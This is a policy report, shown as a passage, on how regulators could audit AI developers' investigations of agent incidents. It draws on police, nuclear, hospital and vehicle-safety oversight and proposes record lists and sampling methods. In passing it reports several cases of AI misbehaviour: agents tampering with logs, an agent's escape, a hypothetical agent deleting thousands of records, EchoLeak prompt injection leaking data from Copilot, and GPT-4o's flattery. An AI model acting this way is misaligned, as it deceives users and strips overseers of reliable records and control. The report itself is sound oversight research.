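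Two of the guide's examples show how much a reviewer needs to see. In the first, a man arrested at a wedding complained that the arrest was unnecessary and racially motivated, and that officers had not spoken to witnesses who would have supported him. The investigator never addressed the arrest or the alleged discrimination. Anyone could find that omission by comparing the complaint with the report, without judging what happened at the wedding. In the second, a woman complained that an officer had been rude during a traffic stop. The reviewer watched the officer's body-worn video before accepting the force's decision to take no further action. This meant looking directly at the incident, but only to check whether the force had described the footage fairly.

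Reviewers sometimes find a procedural error that may not have changed the outcome. Under the 2020 guidance, if the force made a legal error that could have affected the outcome, the reviewer should uphold the complainant's application unless the outcome would inevitably have been the same. The IOPC's *Consultation draft of the statutory guidance* (2026), published on 11 August, would weaken that rule by letting the outcome stand if it would probably have been the same without the error. Similarly, since 2015 English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy when it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different.

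An AI regulator should be wary of copying the change, because to decide that an error probably made no difference, the reviewer has to form a view of the right answer, usually from a file that the error has damaged. If the furniture developer never interviewed the engineer who reported unwanted deletions, its conclusion about permissions may look quite likely to be right, partly because the engineer's evidence is missing.

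In the draft, the IOPC also says that a force should give the reviewer all documents and evidence it created or obtained while handling the complaint. The remedies depend on who conducts the review. A local policing body can only make recommendations, such as that the force investigate again, and the force must respond within 28 days and give reasons if it refuses. When the IOPC reviews an investigation, it can substitute its own findings or direct a new investigation and decide who will run it.

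According to the Morning Star, the share of applications for review that the IOPC upheld fell from 39.5% in 2022–23 to 26.8% in 2025–26. In the IOPC's figures for 2024–25, reviewers rejected the outcome in 275 of 903 complaints that police forces had formally investigated (30%) and in 326 of 1,112 that forces had handled in other ways (29%).

These figures don't measure how many police investigations are poor, because only dissatisfied complainants apply. The decline is also hard to interpret, because forces may have improved or more people may be sending in weak applications. The IOPC's director-general told the Morning Star that some applications written with AI cite legislation that does not exist. Requests rose by 24.3% to 3,051 in 2025–26 (IOPC, 2026). The IOPC completed 3,500 reviews that year while clearing a backlog. It blamed the backlog largely on the change in the law from appeals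 to reviews, because this meant retraining its staff and applying the old and new rules at the same time.

### Root cause analysis at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades problems at power plants by colour, from green to red, and "white" is the mildest grade that brings extra inspection. The NRC considers it most effective and efficient to let the plant's operator explain the problem first and then to review the explanation. NRC procedure 95001, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), sets out the rules for that review.

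Inspectors do not have to evaluate the problem independently, but they may not "merely verify that an evaluation has been performed" without assessing whether it was adequate. They must challenge the operator's work enough to ensure that it has identified the causes correctly. The NRC therefore expects more of its reviewers than ORI does at the first stage. It describes what a root cause should look like, whatever the accident:

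- The problem would not have occurred without it.
- The problem will not recur once the operator corrects it.
- Correcting it will also prevent similar conditions.
- The operator can realistically correct it.

An inspector can apply these conditions without knowing what the cause was. The furniture developer blamed the retailer for giving the agent wider permissions than the manual recommends. The NRC lists "Calling the violation of a requirement a cause" as a common mistake, and blaming the retailer for ignoring the manual comes close to that. The explanation also fails the last condition, since the developer cannot make all its customers careful. In the NRC's example, lightning may be one of the causes of a problem but is not a candidate for the root cause, partly because the operator can't prevent the next strike, whereas a failure to plan for lightning can be a root cause. An inspector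 following this procedure would ask why the agent could delete 4,000 records without anyone's approval.

The list of common mistakes also includes defining the scope too narrowly, leaving out chains of causes and restating the effect as its cause, as in "the agent malfunctioned". Inspectors check whether the operator considered earlier occurrences, gave reasons for ruling out alternative causes and preserved the evidence promptly. They also assess the extent of condition, which is whether the same fault exists elsewhere, such as at other retailers with the same permissions. The extent of cause is whether the same underlying reason could produce different faults, perhaps in an agent that issues refunds. The NRC warns that operators overuse new procedures and training as remedies, and a developer whose only remedy is a clearer manual would raise the same concern.

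The NRC estimates that the inspection takes 16 to 40 hours for one white problem and 80 to 120 hours for two. If the operator's work does not meet an objective, the inspection normally continues or the inspectors return. An older version of the procedure explicitly allowed the NRC to take enforcement action over significant weaknesses or widen the inspection to collect the missing information itself. The NRC generally let the operator correct the weaknesses first, and kept inspection findings open until they were corrected.

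Even when nothing serious has gone wrong, the NRC examines how plants find and fix problems, under procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026). Inspectors read the operator's databases, audits and cause analyses, and can attend its internal meetings. They compare the problems they have noticed with those the operator recorded. They also treat very few reports from a department as a possible warning, because its threshold for reporting may be too high.

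The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that its dedicated reviews take roughly 130 to 160 hours a year at each site, in addition to part of the time spent on other inspections. Resident inspectors, whom the NRC stations at the plants, do much of the work. They already know the plant when they receive a report about it, but their presence does not guarantee that problems are corrected. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, corrosion went uncorrected for years until workers found a cavity in the reactor vessel head in 2002.

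### Hospital accreditation

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit body that accredits American hospitals, cannot fine or close them. Its influence comes largely from the federal government, which accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets most of the conditions for payment under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A hospital that loses accreditation can apply for government inspection instead, but few would choose to.

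The Joint Commission expects a hospital to complete an analysis and an action plan within 45 business days of learning of a "sentinel event". These events include deaths and severe harm unrelated to the natural course of a patient's illness. The Joint Commission accepts an analysis if it is "thorough and credible". For the analysis to be thorough, the hospital must look beyond the individual's mistake to the systems behind it, ask a series of "why" questions and identify the points of risk. For it to be credible, the hospital's leaders and the people closest to the work must take part, and the analysis must be consistent, leave no obvious questions unanswered and explain any finding of "no problem" or "not applicable".

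These criteria let the reviewer judge an analysis largely from the report itself. An assessor with no view on why a surgeon operated on the wrong knee can still see that the report never mentions the missing mark on the patient's leg. The requirement to explain a "no problem" finding would be especially useful for AI incidents, because a developer might write "monitoring: no issue found" when nobody had looked at the alerts.

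The Joint Commission's review of hospitals' own investigations is weaker in practice than on paper. Hospitals report events voluntarily, and they worry that a written analysis could reach a plaintiff's lawyer. The Joint Commission has therefore allowed arrangements that avoid leaving a copy, such as examining the analysis at the hospital. That may encourage candour, but it leaves a thinner record for anyone checking the review later. The Joint Commission can ask for revisions and, if the hospital doesn't respond adequately, put its accreditation at risk.

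In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues cite research showing that private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they examine. Hospitals pay the Joint Commission to accredit them. AI developers that hire their own outside auditors, as six companies have agreed with the White House to do, will have a similar relationship with those auditors, but without the Medicare rules that give the Joint Commission its influence.

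### Tesla's crash reports

The closest example to AI comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver-assistance or automated-driving software was in use shortly before impact. In August 2025 it opened an "audit query", a review of compliance with legal requirements, after noticing that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

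NHTSA set out to establish why Tesla's crash reports were late, how many were affected and what Tesla had done about it. It also planned to check whether other crashes remained unreported and whether the reports it had received contained all the required and available data. It could answer these questions without deciding why any car had crashed, which was a matter for its separate defect investigations. Its records were Tesla's reports and the data behind them, but it could also learn of crashes from police reports, drivers' complaints and lawsuits, so it did not depend entirely on Tesla.

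Even this narrow audit requires some technical understanding. NHTSA must understand how crash data moves from the car to Tesla's servers and then to the staff who file reports before it can accept that a data-collection fault explains the delays. It must also judge whether the repair works. The agency can seek civil penalties and require changes. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after its crash reports left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

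The parallel with AI incidents is limited because most of Tesla's reports concern systems that a human driver must supervise, and because the query examined the company's reporting, not a completed crash investigation. A regulator could still ask most of the same questions of a developer that reported an agent's escape late and blamed its logging system.

### Why a reviewer needs some view of the substance

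| Reviewer | Test | Records seen | Remedy | How far into the substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORI (universities) | Timely, fair, and thorough, objective and competent enough to support the conclusions | Report, transcripts, evidence inventory, analyses; secured evidence on request | Return the record; compliance action; own finding of misconduct | Limited at first, then a full merits review if ORI proceeds |
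| IOPC (police complaints) | Outcome "reasonable and proportionate" | Documents and evidence from the handling of the complaint | Substitute findings or direct a new investigation | Judges the outcome, but accepts any reasonable one |
| NRC (nuclear plants) | Causes correctly identified; corrective action prompt and effective | Cause analysis, internal databases, interviews, the plant itself | Further inspection; enforcement | Challenges the reasoning in detail without redoing the analysis |
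| Joint Commission (hospitals; private) | "Thorough and credible" | The hospital's analysis and action plan, sometimes only on site | Ask for revision; accreditation at risk | Checks depth, participation and internal consistency |
| NHTSA (Tesla's crash reports) | Reports on time and complete | Reports, underlying data, outside sources | Civil penalties; required changes | Technical, but confined to the reporting failure |

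NHTSA has the easiest task, because a date is either within the limit or outside it. The other four use words such as "thorough", "reasonable" or "adequate", which they cannot apply without some view of the incident. Two interviews by the furniture developer might be plenty if the logs show a simple permission error, but twenty would be too few if the same model deleted records at nine companies. An auditor who refuses to think about what may have happened cannot tell which number is enough and will end up counting interviews.

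Each reviewer therefore limits its review, but in a different way. ORI looks at whether the work supports the conclusion. The IOPC accepts a range of answers and intervenes only when a conclusion falls outside it. The NRC applies general conditions that any root cause should meet, and the Joint Commission looks for contradictions and unanswered questions. An auditor of AI developers could combine these approaches. In the furniture case, the auditor could properly write that the report does not explain why the agent treated "merge" as "delete", that nobody tested other explanations, and that the conclusion therefore lacks support. An auditor who wrote that the model's reading of "merge" had caused the deletions would be carrying out a merits review.

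In practice, it will be hard to keep process review separate from merits review. An auditor who believes the model was at fault can keep requesting further inquiries until the developer agrees, while claiming that each request is only about thoroughness. Critics say some American judges do something similar when they dislike a policy, sending the rule back to the agency for better reasons. The auditor can reduce this risk by tying each objection to a published rule or to a specific record the investigators ignored. The auditor should also accept the original conclusion if a proper second inquiry reaches it again. If only a different answer would satisfy the auditor, the regulator should openly begin a merits review.

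### What carries over to AI developers

The rules on handling evidence would be the easiest to apply to AI developers. Securing records before alerting the people involved, transcribing interviews, excluding investigators with a conflict of interest and explaining abandoned lines of enquiry work the same way in a software company as in a university. A regulator could adopt these rules without settling any question about how language models work, and a developer could adopt them now in its own framework, which California's Attorney General could then enforce. Most of ORI's rules would need little more than changes in terminology. The NRC's list of mistakes in cause analysis would apply nearly as well, since it describes errors in reasoning.

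ORI and the IOPC also benefit from people outside the investigating team who read its account critically and have a reason to contest it. An accused scientist gets the draft report and access to the evidence, with 30 days to comment, and a police complainant can start a review. After an AI incident, the developer is both the investigator and the party at fault, if anyone is, and the nearest equivalent of a complainant is the customer or victim. The furniture retailer could review the investigation this way if the developer had to show it the draft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds a similar benefit in reporting systems, citing a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which reports from air traffic staff added information to 7% of the reports others had already filed in the federal database.

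Wei and Heim also studied nine safety-critical American industries and found that incident reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. People tell a reviewer more when they don't expect a fine. The Joint Commission, which takes voluntary reports and reads them in confidence, leans towards learning, while NHTSA leans towards accountability. An AI regulator that audits investigations under the threat of penalties should expect interviewees to be guarded, and may need a separate confidential channel for near misses.

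Technical standards are harder to borrow. An inspector at a nuclear plant can compare a valve with its design specification and the applicable quality rules, and the plant's operator can choose among established methods of cause analysis. Wei and Heim describe incident investigation and analysis as immature in AI. The NRC's conditions for a root cause depend on someone being able to remove the cause and show that the problem does not come back. OpenAI tentatively attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a combination of several changes, and that explanation would be difficult to test this way. An auditor of AI incidents should therefore be more willing to accept "we could not determine the cause" from a developer that shows what it tried. The NRC also allows for unknown causes. When an operator cannot find the cause of a serious event, NRC inspectors consider whether the operator followed its own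 programme.

The largest gap in AI oversight is the lack of resident inspectors. They can compare an operator's account with what they recently saw on site, whereas the AI Office has learned of some incidents from the press. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies take a larger part in auditing where risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and the market is concentrated, all of which are true of advanced AI. The small number of leading developers makes the gap easier to close, since placing a few officials at each would cost far less than covering every company that uses a model. Doing so would require new legal powers in Europe and the United States, and rules to stop the officials from growing too close to the developers.

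Even the AI Office's small safety staff could manage the 16 to 40 hours that the NRC estimates for a single white problem. But that estimate depends on inspectors who already know the plant, an operator with an orderly system for recording problems, and a settled idea of what a cause analysis contains. A regulator's first audit of an AI developer would have none of these and could easily take several times as long.

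## The records an auditor needs

No rule obliges an AI developer to keep its investigators' papers in any particular form. A regulator that asks for "the investigation file" may therefore receive only the final report and whatever else the developer thinks supports it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommended that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve. Until they do, the regulator has to name each record in its request. Some records will be missing, often for innocent reasons, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before drawing any conclusions.

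### How the company set up the inquiry

The scope statement lets an auditor compare what the company chose to examine with what it knew at the time. Amendments to the statement matter as much as the original. Suppose the furniture developer first planned to check the agent's deletions at all its customers, then, two days after a second customer complained, limited the inquiry to one retailer. An auditor with only the final version would see a narrow inquiry carried out in full. With both versions, the auditor would ask who narrowed it and why. If there is no scope statement, the investigators probably set the limits as they went along, or wrote them into the report afterwards to match what they had examined.

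The letter appointing the investigators and an organisation chart from the time together show who chose them, who received their findings and who could replace them. If outside experts investigated, the auditor also needs their contract, because it often sets the scope of their work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that forensic investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests beyond those requested by the lawyers who hired them. If nobody appointed investigators, the engineers who repaired the agent probably also explained the failure, which is quick but leaves them judging their own system.

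### What evidence the company kept

A preservation order tells staff and automated systems to stop deleting records. The auditor compares the time of the order with the time of the first alert and the date the logs were due to expire. The custody log records who copied each piece of evidence, from which system and when, and who has opened the copy since. Without this log, the developer can't show that the evidence is sound, even if it is.

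According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company arranged to preserve files that its agents had left on an outside service. It also reimaged compromised machines, meaning it wiped them and reinstalled the software. In a case like that, a custody log would show what the responders had copied off the machines before wiping them.

Alerts and tickets from the weeks before an incident show what the company could have known. The auditor should request all of them for a fixed period, because a selection made by the investigators would leave out whatever they overlooked. The records may be stored in several places. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen exchanges as they happen, slower classifiers that re-examine the flagged ones, and periodic reviews of pooled logs. Customers' complaints are usually kept somewhere else. Records of how each alert was handled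 also help, since staff who face hundreds a day may close a real one within seconds. If the file contains no earlier alerts, there may have been none, or the investigators may have begun their search on the night of the deletions.

Sidhu and colleagues would preserve organisational records such as escalation paths and registers of risk assumptions. These might show whether anyone at the furniture developer had decided that the agent could delete thousands of records without a person confirming it.

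### Why the selection query matters

Investigators rarely read everything an agent did. The furniture developer's agent might handle 60,000 sessions in a month, and investigators might use a search or filter to pick the few dozen they read. The auditor needs a record of that search or filter as much as the transcripts it returned.

Suppose the investigators want to know whether the agent had wrongly deleted records before. They search February's sessions for deletions that returned an error, find eleven failed attempts, all harmless, and report that a review of earlier sessions found no similar case. But the agent had permission to delete records, so a wrongful deletion would not have returned an error, and the search could not have found it. The eleven transcripts are genuine and accurately quoted, but they would not reveal this mistake to an auditor. The auditor also needs the search query,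 which shows that the investigators looked only for failed deletions.

The strength of a clean result also depends on how the investigators selected the sessions. If a fraction *p* of all sessions contain an unwanted deletion and the investigators draw *n* sessions at random, the chance that they miss every bad one is roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one session in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 100 misses them all about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. So 300 clean sessions drawn at random are fair evidence that the fault affects fewer than 1% of sessions. If a keyword search selected those 300 sessions, they don't support that estimate, because the bad sessions may not contain the keyword. Keyword searches are still the better way to find rare events when the investigators know what to look for, but they are a poor way to rule such events out.

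The list of data sources should name every system that could hold relevant records and explain why the investigators left any out. For each search, the auditor needs the exact query, the date someone ran it, the number of records before and after filtering, and how the investigators chose which results to read. The query includes any date range. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI defined the week in scope, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. If a language model sorted the transcripts, the record should include its prompt and version. It should also include the model's saved results, because a second run may sort the same transcripts differently.

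If a developer claims there were no other cases but can't produce its queries, the auditor can't check the claim and should record it as unsupported, even though it may be true.

### How the investigators reached their conclusion

Interview notes show whom the investigators asked, when, and about what. An auditor can compare the list of interviewees with the names on earlier tickets and see, for example, that nobody spoke to an engineer who had reported unwanted deletions. The notes should also record who else was in the room, since a junior engineer may say less in front of the head of product. If the final report relies on "discussions with staff" and no notes exist, the auditor can't check that part without interviewing people again.

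A list of the explanations the investigators considered and dropped is the best evidence that they had an open mind. In the furniture case, a fair list would include the wide permissions, the agent's reading of "merge", a badly worded standing instruction from the developer, and hidden instructions in a customer's message. The investigators would record the evidence on each one, any test they ran, and when and why they dropped it.

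The auditor can quickly check the investigators' list of possible causes against the categories that Ezell and colleagues propose. A list that contains only contextual factors, such as permissions and unclear requests, may be correct, but a developer can often blame these factors on its customer. The auditor should therefore ask whether anyone looked for system factors, for which the developer is usually responsible. If there is no list, the investigators may have settled on a cause at the start, or they may have debated the possible causes in chat messages that nobody saved.

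Drafts and the comments on them show when a conclusion changed and who wanted the change. Edits alone prove little, because first drafts contain mistakes and loose wording. The auditor looks for findings that were removed without new evidence. For example, PwC removed a warning from a report for New York's banking regulator after its client, the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, asked it to. Ordinary office software keeps earlier versions by default, so if a long report has no drafts, someone probably deleted them or wrote the report elsewhere.

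The final report is the record a developer is most likely to volunteer. For a tracing test, it should cite a log entry, interview or document for each factual claim so that the auditor can follow the claim back to its source. A report without these citations may be accurate, but it will take far longer to check.

The auditor also needs evidence that the company completed its corrective actions. A deployment record is better evidence than a closed ticket, because someone can close a ticket without making the fix. The record is stronger still with a test that fails on the old version of the agent and passes on the new one, and a list of the customers who received the fix. The auditor should also ask for recommendations the company rejected. Companies have a motive not to write these down. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the danger of listing nine remedies is that the client adopts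 three and then suffers an incident that one of the others would have prevented.

### Which of the agent's own records belong in a process audit

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence on an agent incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Their list is for people looking for the cause, and a process auditor needs much less of it.

Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not tell from the public record whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands or had recognised them and complied. To settle the question, they write, an investigator would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, as well as the model's written reasoning and the change history of Copilot's defences.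 A process auditor would check whether Microsoft's investigators had obtained those records and whether their account matched the records, but would not have to settle the question itself.

The table divides the list by Ezell and colleagues accordingly.

| Record | What a process audit needs | What a merits review adds |
|---|---|---|
| Log metadata: times and identifiers for sessions, models and components | All of it for the period in scope, and some weeks on either side | Little more |
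| User prompts, outside information, written reasoning, responses and actions | The entries that the developer's report cites, and a sample of those the investigators found but left out | The complete sequence |
| Standing instructions, and logs of the software around the model | Entries on which a finding depends | Complete logs for each component |
| System documentation and change logs | Date and short description of each change | Details of training data, feedback and methods |
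| Program code and settings, such as random seeds | Proof that the developer kept them | The contents, to reconstruct the incident |
| Access to the model | None | The same version in the same environment |
| Tool versions and permissions | Permissions on the day, and any later change to them | Full technical documentation |
| Tool actions, errors and state | Entries that the report cites | The state before, during and after the incident |

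Metadata is the only category of records that a process auditor needs nearly in full. It contains no conversations, but the auditor can use its times and identifiers to count sessions, notice if an hour of records is missing and see which model version was running. Metadata can still reveal something about users, so it needs some protection.

The table includes proof of preservation because a process audit may escalate. If the developer has deleted the version of the model involved, nobody can later rerun the agent under the same conditions. An auditor only has to establish that a preserved copy exists and who can alter it, and doesn't have to open it.

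The developer doesn't hold every record an auditor needs. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may have the only record of the permissions and account settings they gave an agent. In the furniture case, the retailer's database log would show each deletion, and the developer could not have edited it.

### Logs that expire, and logs that an agent could change

In the furniture case the agent deletes the records on 14 March, and the engineer's ticket about earlier deletions dates from 12 February. With a 30-day retention period, the logs behind that ticket expire on the day the incident begins. The incident logs expire on 13 April, so they outlast a three-week investigation but are gone before a regulator that sends its first letter in May can request them.

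Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest a longer default where the risk is higher, such as when an agent can make purchases through a user's account. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it kept material for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. But Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. For those customers, the developer may have no transcripts to preserve, and the auditor would depend on whatever the customer kept. A sensible rule would require the developer to suspend deletion at the first credible report of harm, before anyone has graded its severity.

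An agent with permission to write files may overwrite logs by accident or alter them in pursuit of its task. Greenblatt reports that agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs. Developers can reduce this risk by sending logs to a separate system that agents can't write to. An auditor can also compare the developer's records with ones kept by someone else, such as the retailer's database log. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents, which matters when several share an account.

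The developer seals a copy of its logs so that an auditor can detect any later change. It computes a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes even slightly, and sends the string to the regulator. The logs stay on the developer's premises. Months later, the auditor computes the hash of the stored copy again. If the two strings match, nobody has changed the copy since the developer sealed it.

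If the developer hashes each record separately, it can later show the auditor one transcript and prove that it belongs to the sealed set without disclosing the rest. It should add a random value to each record before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess by hashing it. Hashing does not detect changes made before sealing. If an agent edited a log on 14 March and the developer sealed it on 16 March, the hash would match the edited version.

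### Transcripts that contain users' data

An investigation can involve copying thousands of user conversations unrelated to the incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that privacy concerns remain because researchers have shown that such data can sometimes be traced back to individuals.

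Another remedy is to let the auditor read the records on site. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the OpenAI agents. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to the opening of their account, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A regulator could require a similar statement, with a list of the redactions.

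An auditor who reads records on site leaves with notes but no copy, so a later dispute about a transcript would depend on the developer's copy. A hash of the transcript solves most of this problem if the regulator has it before the visit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists other options for a company's own auditors that a regulator could borrow, including tiers of access, isolated "clean rooms", and limits on how long and how fast someone can read.

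### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. In the US, a related rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If the lawyers hire technical experts, the protection can extend to the experts' work, so companies often put lawyers in charge after a cyberattack. OpenAI says the outside experts who helped with its response, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel". This common arrangement is not a sign of concealment, but a claim of privilege could prevent an auditor from seeing the experts' notes and reports.

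Schwarcz and colleagues studied how lawyers affect the records of cyberattack investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Nearly all the lawyers said they helped shape any report that was written. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

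Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, and several said they would be unlikely to want one when it had been very poor. A missing report is therefore a sign of unwelcome findings, but a weak one, since some lawyers routinely avoid reports. Schwarcz and colleagues also caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is, and their evidence concerns cyberattacks, mostly under American law. AI developers face much the same incentives, though those that have signed the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a final report.

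Privilege generally covers communications, not the underlying facts. Logs, alerts and tickets that existed before lawyers became involved remain available, even if the company later sent copies to its lawyers. For documents withheld as privileged, the auditor can ask for a list that gives the date, author, recipients and general subject of each. The list would show whom investigators interviewed without disclosing what anyone said.

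The regulator can also require a separate factual record outside the privileged file. Companies can evidently produce one, since a lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the firm writes a separate report when European data protection law or American health privacy law requires a company to document its findings. Lawyers can shape this record too, so the requirement should list facts that leave little discretion in drafting, such as the evidence collected, the queries run, the people interviewed and the dates. Running two full investigations, one for lawyers and one for everyone else, is less promising. The retailer Target did so after a 2013 breach because payment card rules required one of them, but the lawyers in the study thought this too costly to copy.

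A company that shows a privileged document to a regulator may lose the protection against everyone else, including people who are suing it. Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law to create a privilege for incident response that survives such sharing, combined with compulsory collection of raw evidence that plaintiffs could use. This would suit a process auditor, who needs frank notes more than admissible ones. The furniture retailer might like it less, since it would get the logs but lose access to the investigators' opinion of them.

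European law may already favour the regulator on legal privilege. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that privilege doesn't cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, and covers those with outside lawyers only if the lawyers are qualified in the European Economic Area. The Commission could argue for the same limits under the AI Act. Developers would probably contest them, because they would expose much of the legal advice that an American developer receives.

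### An existing duty to keep a record

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains one example of a duty to keep records for an auditor. Article 33(5) requires a company to document any breach of personal data, including the facts, the effects and the remedial action. The documentation must "enable the supervisory authority to verify compliance" with the rules on notification. The duty covers even breaches too minor to report, so the authority can check whether the company was right not to report them.

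In 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately. Twitter had documents about the incident, but the regulator did not consider them sufficient for checking compliance.

The GDPR could apply even to the furniture case, because an accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach. The retailer decides how to use its clients' data, so it would normally have to document the breach. The developer would have to tell the retailer about the breach without undue delay. An auditor would then have a second account, written by the retailer. But Article 33(5) covers only the breach and the response to it, and doesn't require a company to record how its investigators chose their evidence or why they rejected an explanation. The record is meant for the data protection authority, and the AI Office has no general right to it.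 A similar clause for AI incidents would also need to require a record of the investigation's scope, the queries and the rejected explanations.

### A minimum request list

The regulator should state in its request letter what period the records must cover, for example from 90 days before the incident to the date of the request. A company that lacks a requested record should say so and explain why.

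1. The scope statement and every amendment, with dates, authors and reasons.
2. The investigators' names, appointment letters or contracts, reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest.
3. Preservation orders, the custody log, and hashes of the sealed evidence with the date of sealing.
4. A list of all systems that could hold relevant records, marked to show which ones the investigators searched, and the retention period of each.
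5. The exact text of every selection query, with its date and the number of records before and after filtering. For sorting by a language model, the prompt, version and saved results.
6. All alerts, tickets and complaints in the period about the same agent or the same kind of failure, with the action that staff took on each.
7. Log metadata for the whole period, and the full entries that the final report cites.
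8. A change log for the agent, its permissions and its tools, including changes that staff made to contain the incident.
9. A list of interviews with dates and people present, and the notes.
10. The explanations that the investigators considered, with the evidence for and against each and the reason for dropping it.
11. Drafts of the report, with comments and the names of the commenters.
12. The final report, with a source for each factual claim, and any earlier reports to other authorities.
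13. Recommendations, accepted or rejected, with evidence of completion for the accepted ones.
14. A list of everything that the company has withheld, redacted or lost, with the reason for each.

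## Carrying out the audit step by step

Auditors in established fields work through a company's records in a fairly settled order. Their usual reference is ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Under this standard, auditors check that the audit is feasible, review documents, plan the work, hold an opening meeting, collect and verify information, reach findings, hold a closing meeting, report and follow up. ISO wrote it for audits of management systems, such as a factory's quality controls, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence.

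Two public bodies have published more practical detail. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and audits how organisations handle personal data, sometimes without their consent. American inspectors general, who investigate fraud and misconduct in federal agencies, review samples of one another's closed investigations about every three years. Their council, CIGIE, sets out the procedure in its *Quality Assurance Review Guidelines for Offices of Investigations* (2025). These peer reviews are the closest existing practice to auditing a developer's investigations, although inspectors general mostly investigate other people and a developer investigates itself.

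### Choosing which investigations to audit

A regulator can audit the investigation of every serious incident, a random sample of all investigations, or the investigations that look most doubtful. Choosing by risk directs limited staff time to where problems are likely, for example to a developer that reported late or has had the same failure twice. But the regulator then looks only where it already has suspicions, so it misses bad investigations that are written up well. A random sample can include these. It also gives the developer a reason to keep every file in order and lets the regulator estimate how common poor investigations are, but it misses many cases.

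Suppose a developer closes 40 investigations a year and four of them are seriously deficient. The regulator draws ten at random. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the chance that all ten come from the 36 sound investigations is

C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) = (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

So the sample includes at least one deficient investigation about 70% of the time, which would also be the chance of catching one if the auditor recognised every deficient investigation. If the auditor recognises each one only half the time, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of them in a sample with *k* deficient investigations is 0.5ᵏ.

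| Deficient investigations in the sample | Chance of drawing that many | Chance that the auditor misses them all | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.25 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0625 | 0.000 |

The products add up to 0.58, so the audit catches at least one deficient investigation only about 42% of the time.

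Increasing the sample to 20 investigations, with the same auditor, raises the chance to 69%, almost exactly what a perfect auditor would achieve with ten. CIGIE sets a minimum of 20 when an office has closed between 21 and 100 cases, and has reviewers read every file when there are 20 or fewer. These sample sizes suit CIGIE's purpose of rating an office's system as a whole, since isolated lapses don't usually produce a bad rating.

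An AI regulator often cares about one investigation in particular. Suppose the developer mishandled its inquiry into the worst incident of the year. A random sample of ten includes that inquiry one time in four, so an auditor who catches half of such problems has a one in eight chance of finding this one. If the regulator audits every serious case, the chance rises to one in two. The main argument for auditing all serious cases is that even a more skilled auditor can't find problems in a case the regulator never opened. The remaining one in two chance of missing the problem is a good argument for giving each case a second reader.

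The workload is manageable if few cases are serious. At 100 hours each, auditing all 40 of one developer's investigations would occupy more than two people for a year, but auditing six serious ones would take one person about 15 weeks.

Developers usually grade the severity of their own incidents, so auditing only the serious ones would give them a reason to grade incidents down. Regulators should also audit a small random sample of the rest, including reports that staff closed without investigating. They can also reward candour through their choice of what to audit. Under the NRC's current procedure, a problem graded "white" that the plant's own staff found doesn't get the special inspection, and inspectors instead follow it up among their annual samples. A regulator could similarly scrutinise minor incidents less closely if the developer found and reported them itself.

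### Choosing when to audit

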